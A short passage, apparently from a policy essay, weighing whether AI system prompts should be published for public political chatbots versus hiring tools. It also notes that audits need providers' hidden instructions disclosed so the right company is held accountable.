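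The case for publishing the prompt is stronger for a public chatbot that discusses politics with millions of people, because its users cannot commission audits and few trade secrets are at stake. Applicants screened by a hiring tool would gain more from independent tests and a right to have their own case examined than from reading a prompt whose effects they could not judge. In either case, a provider that adds hidden instructions above the deployer's prompt would have to cooperate, because an auditor who sees only the deployer's part could blame the wrong company.
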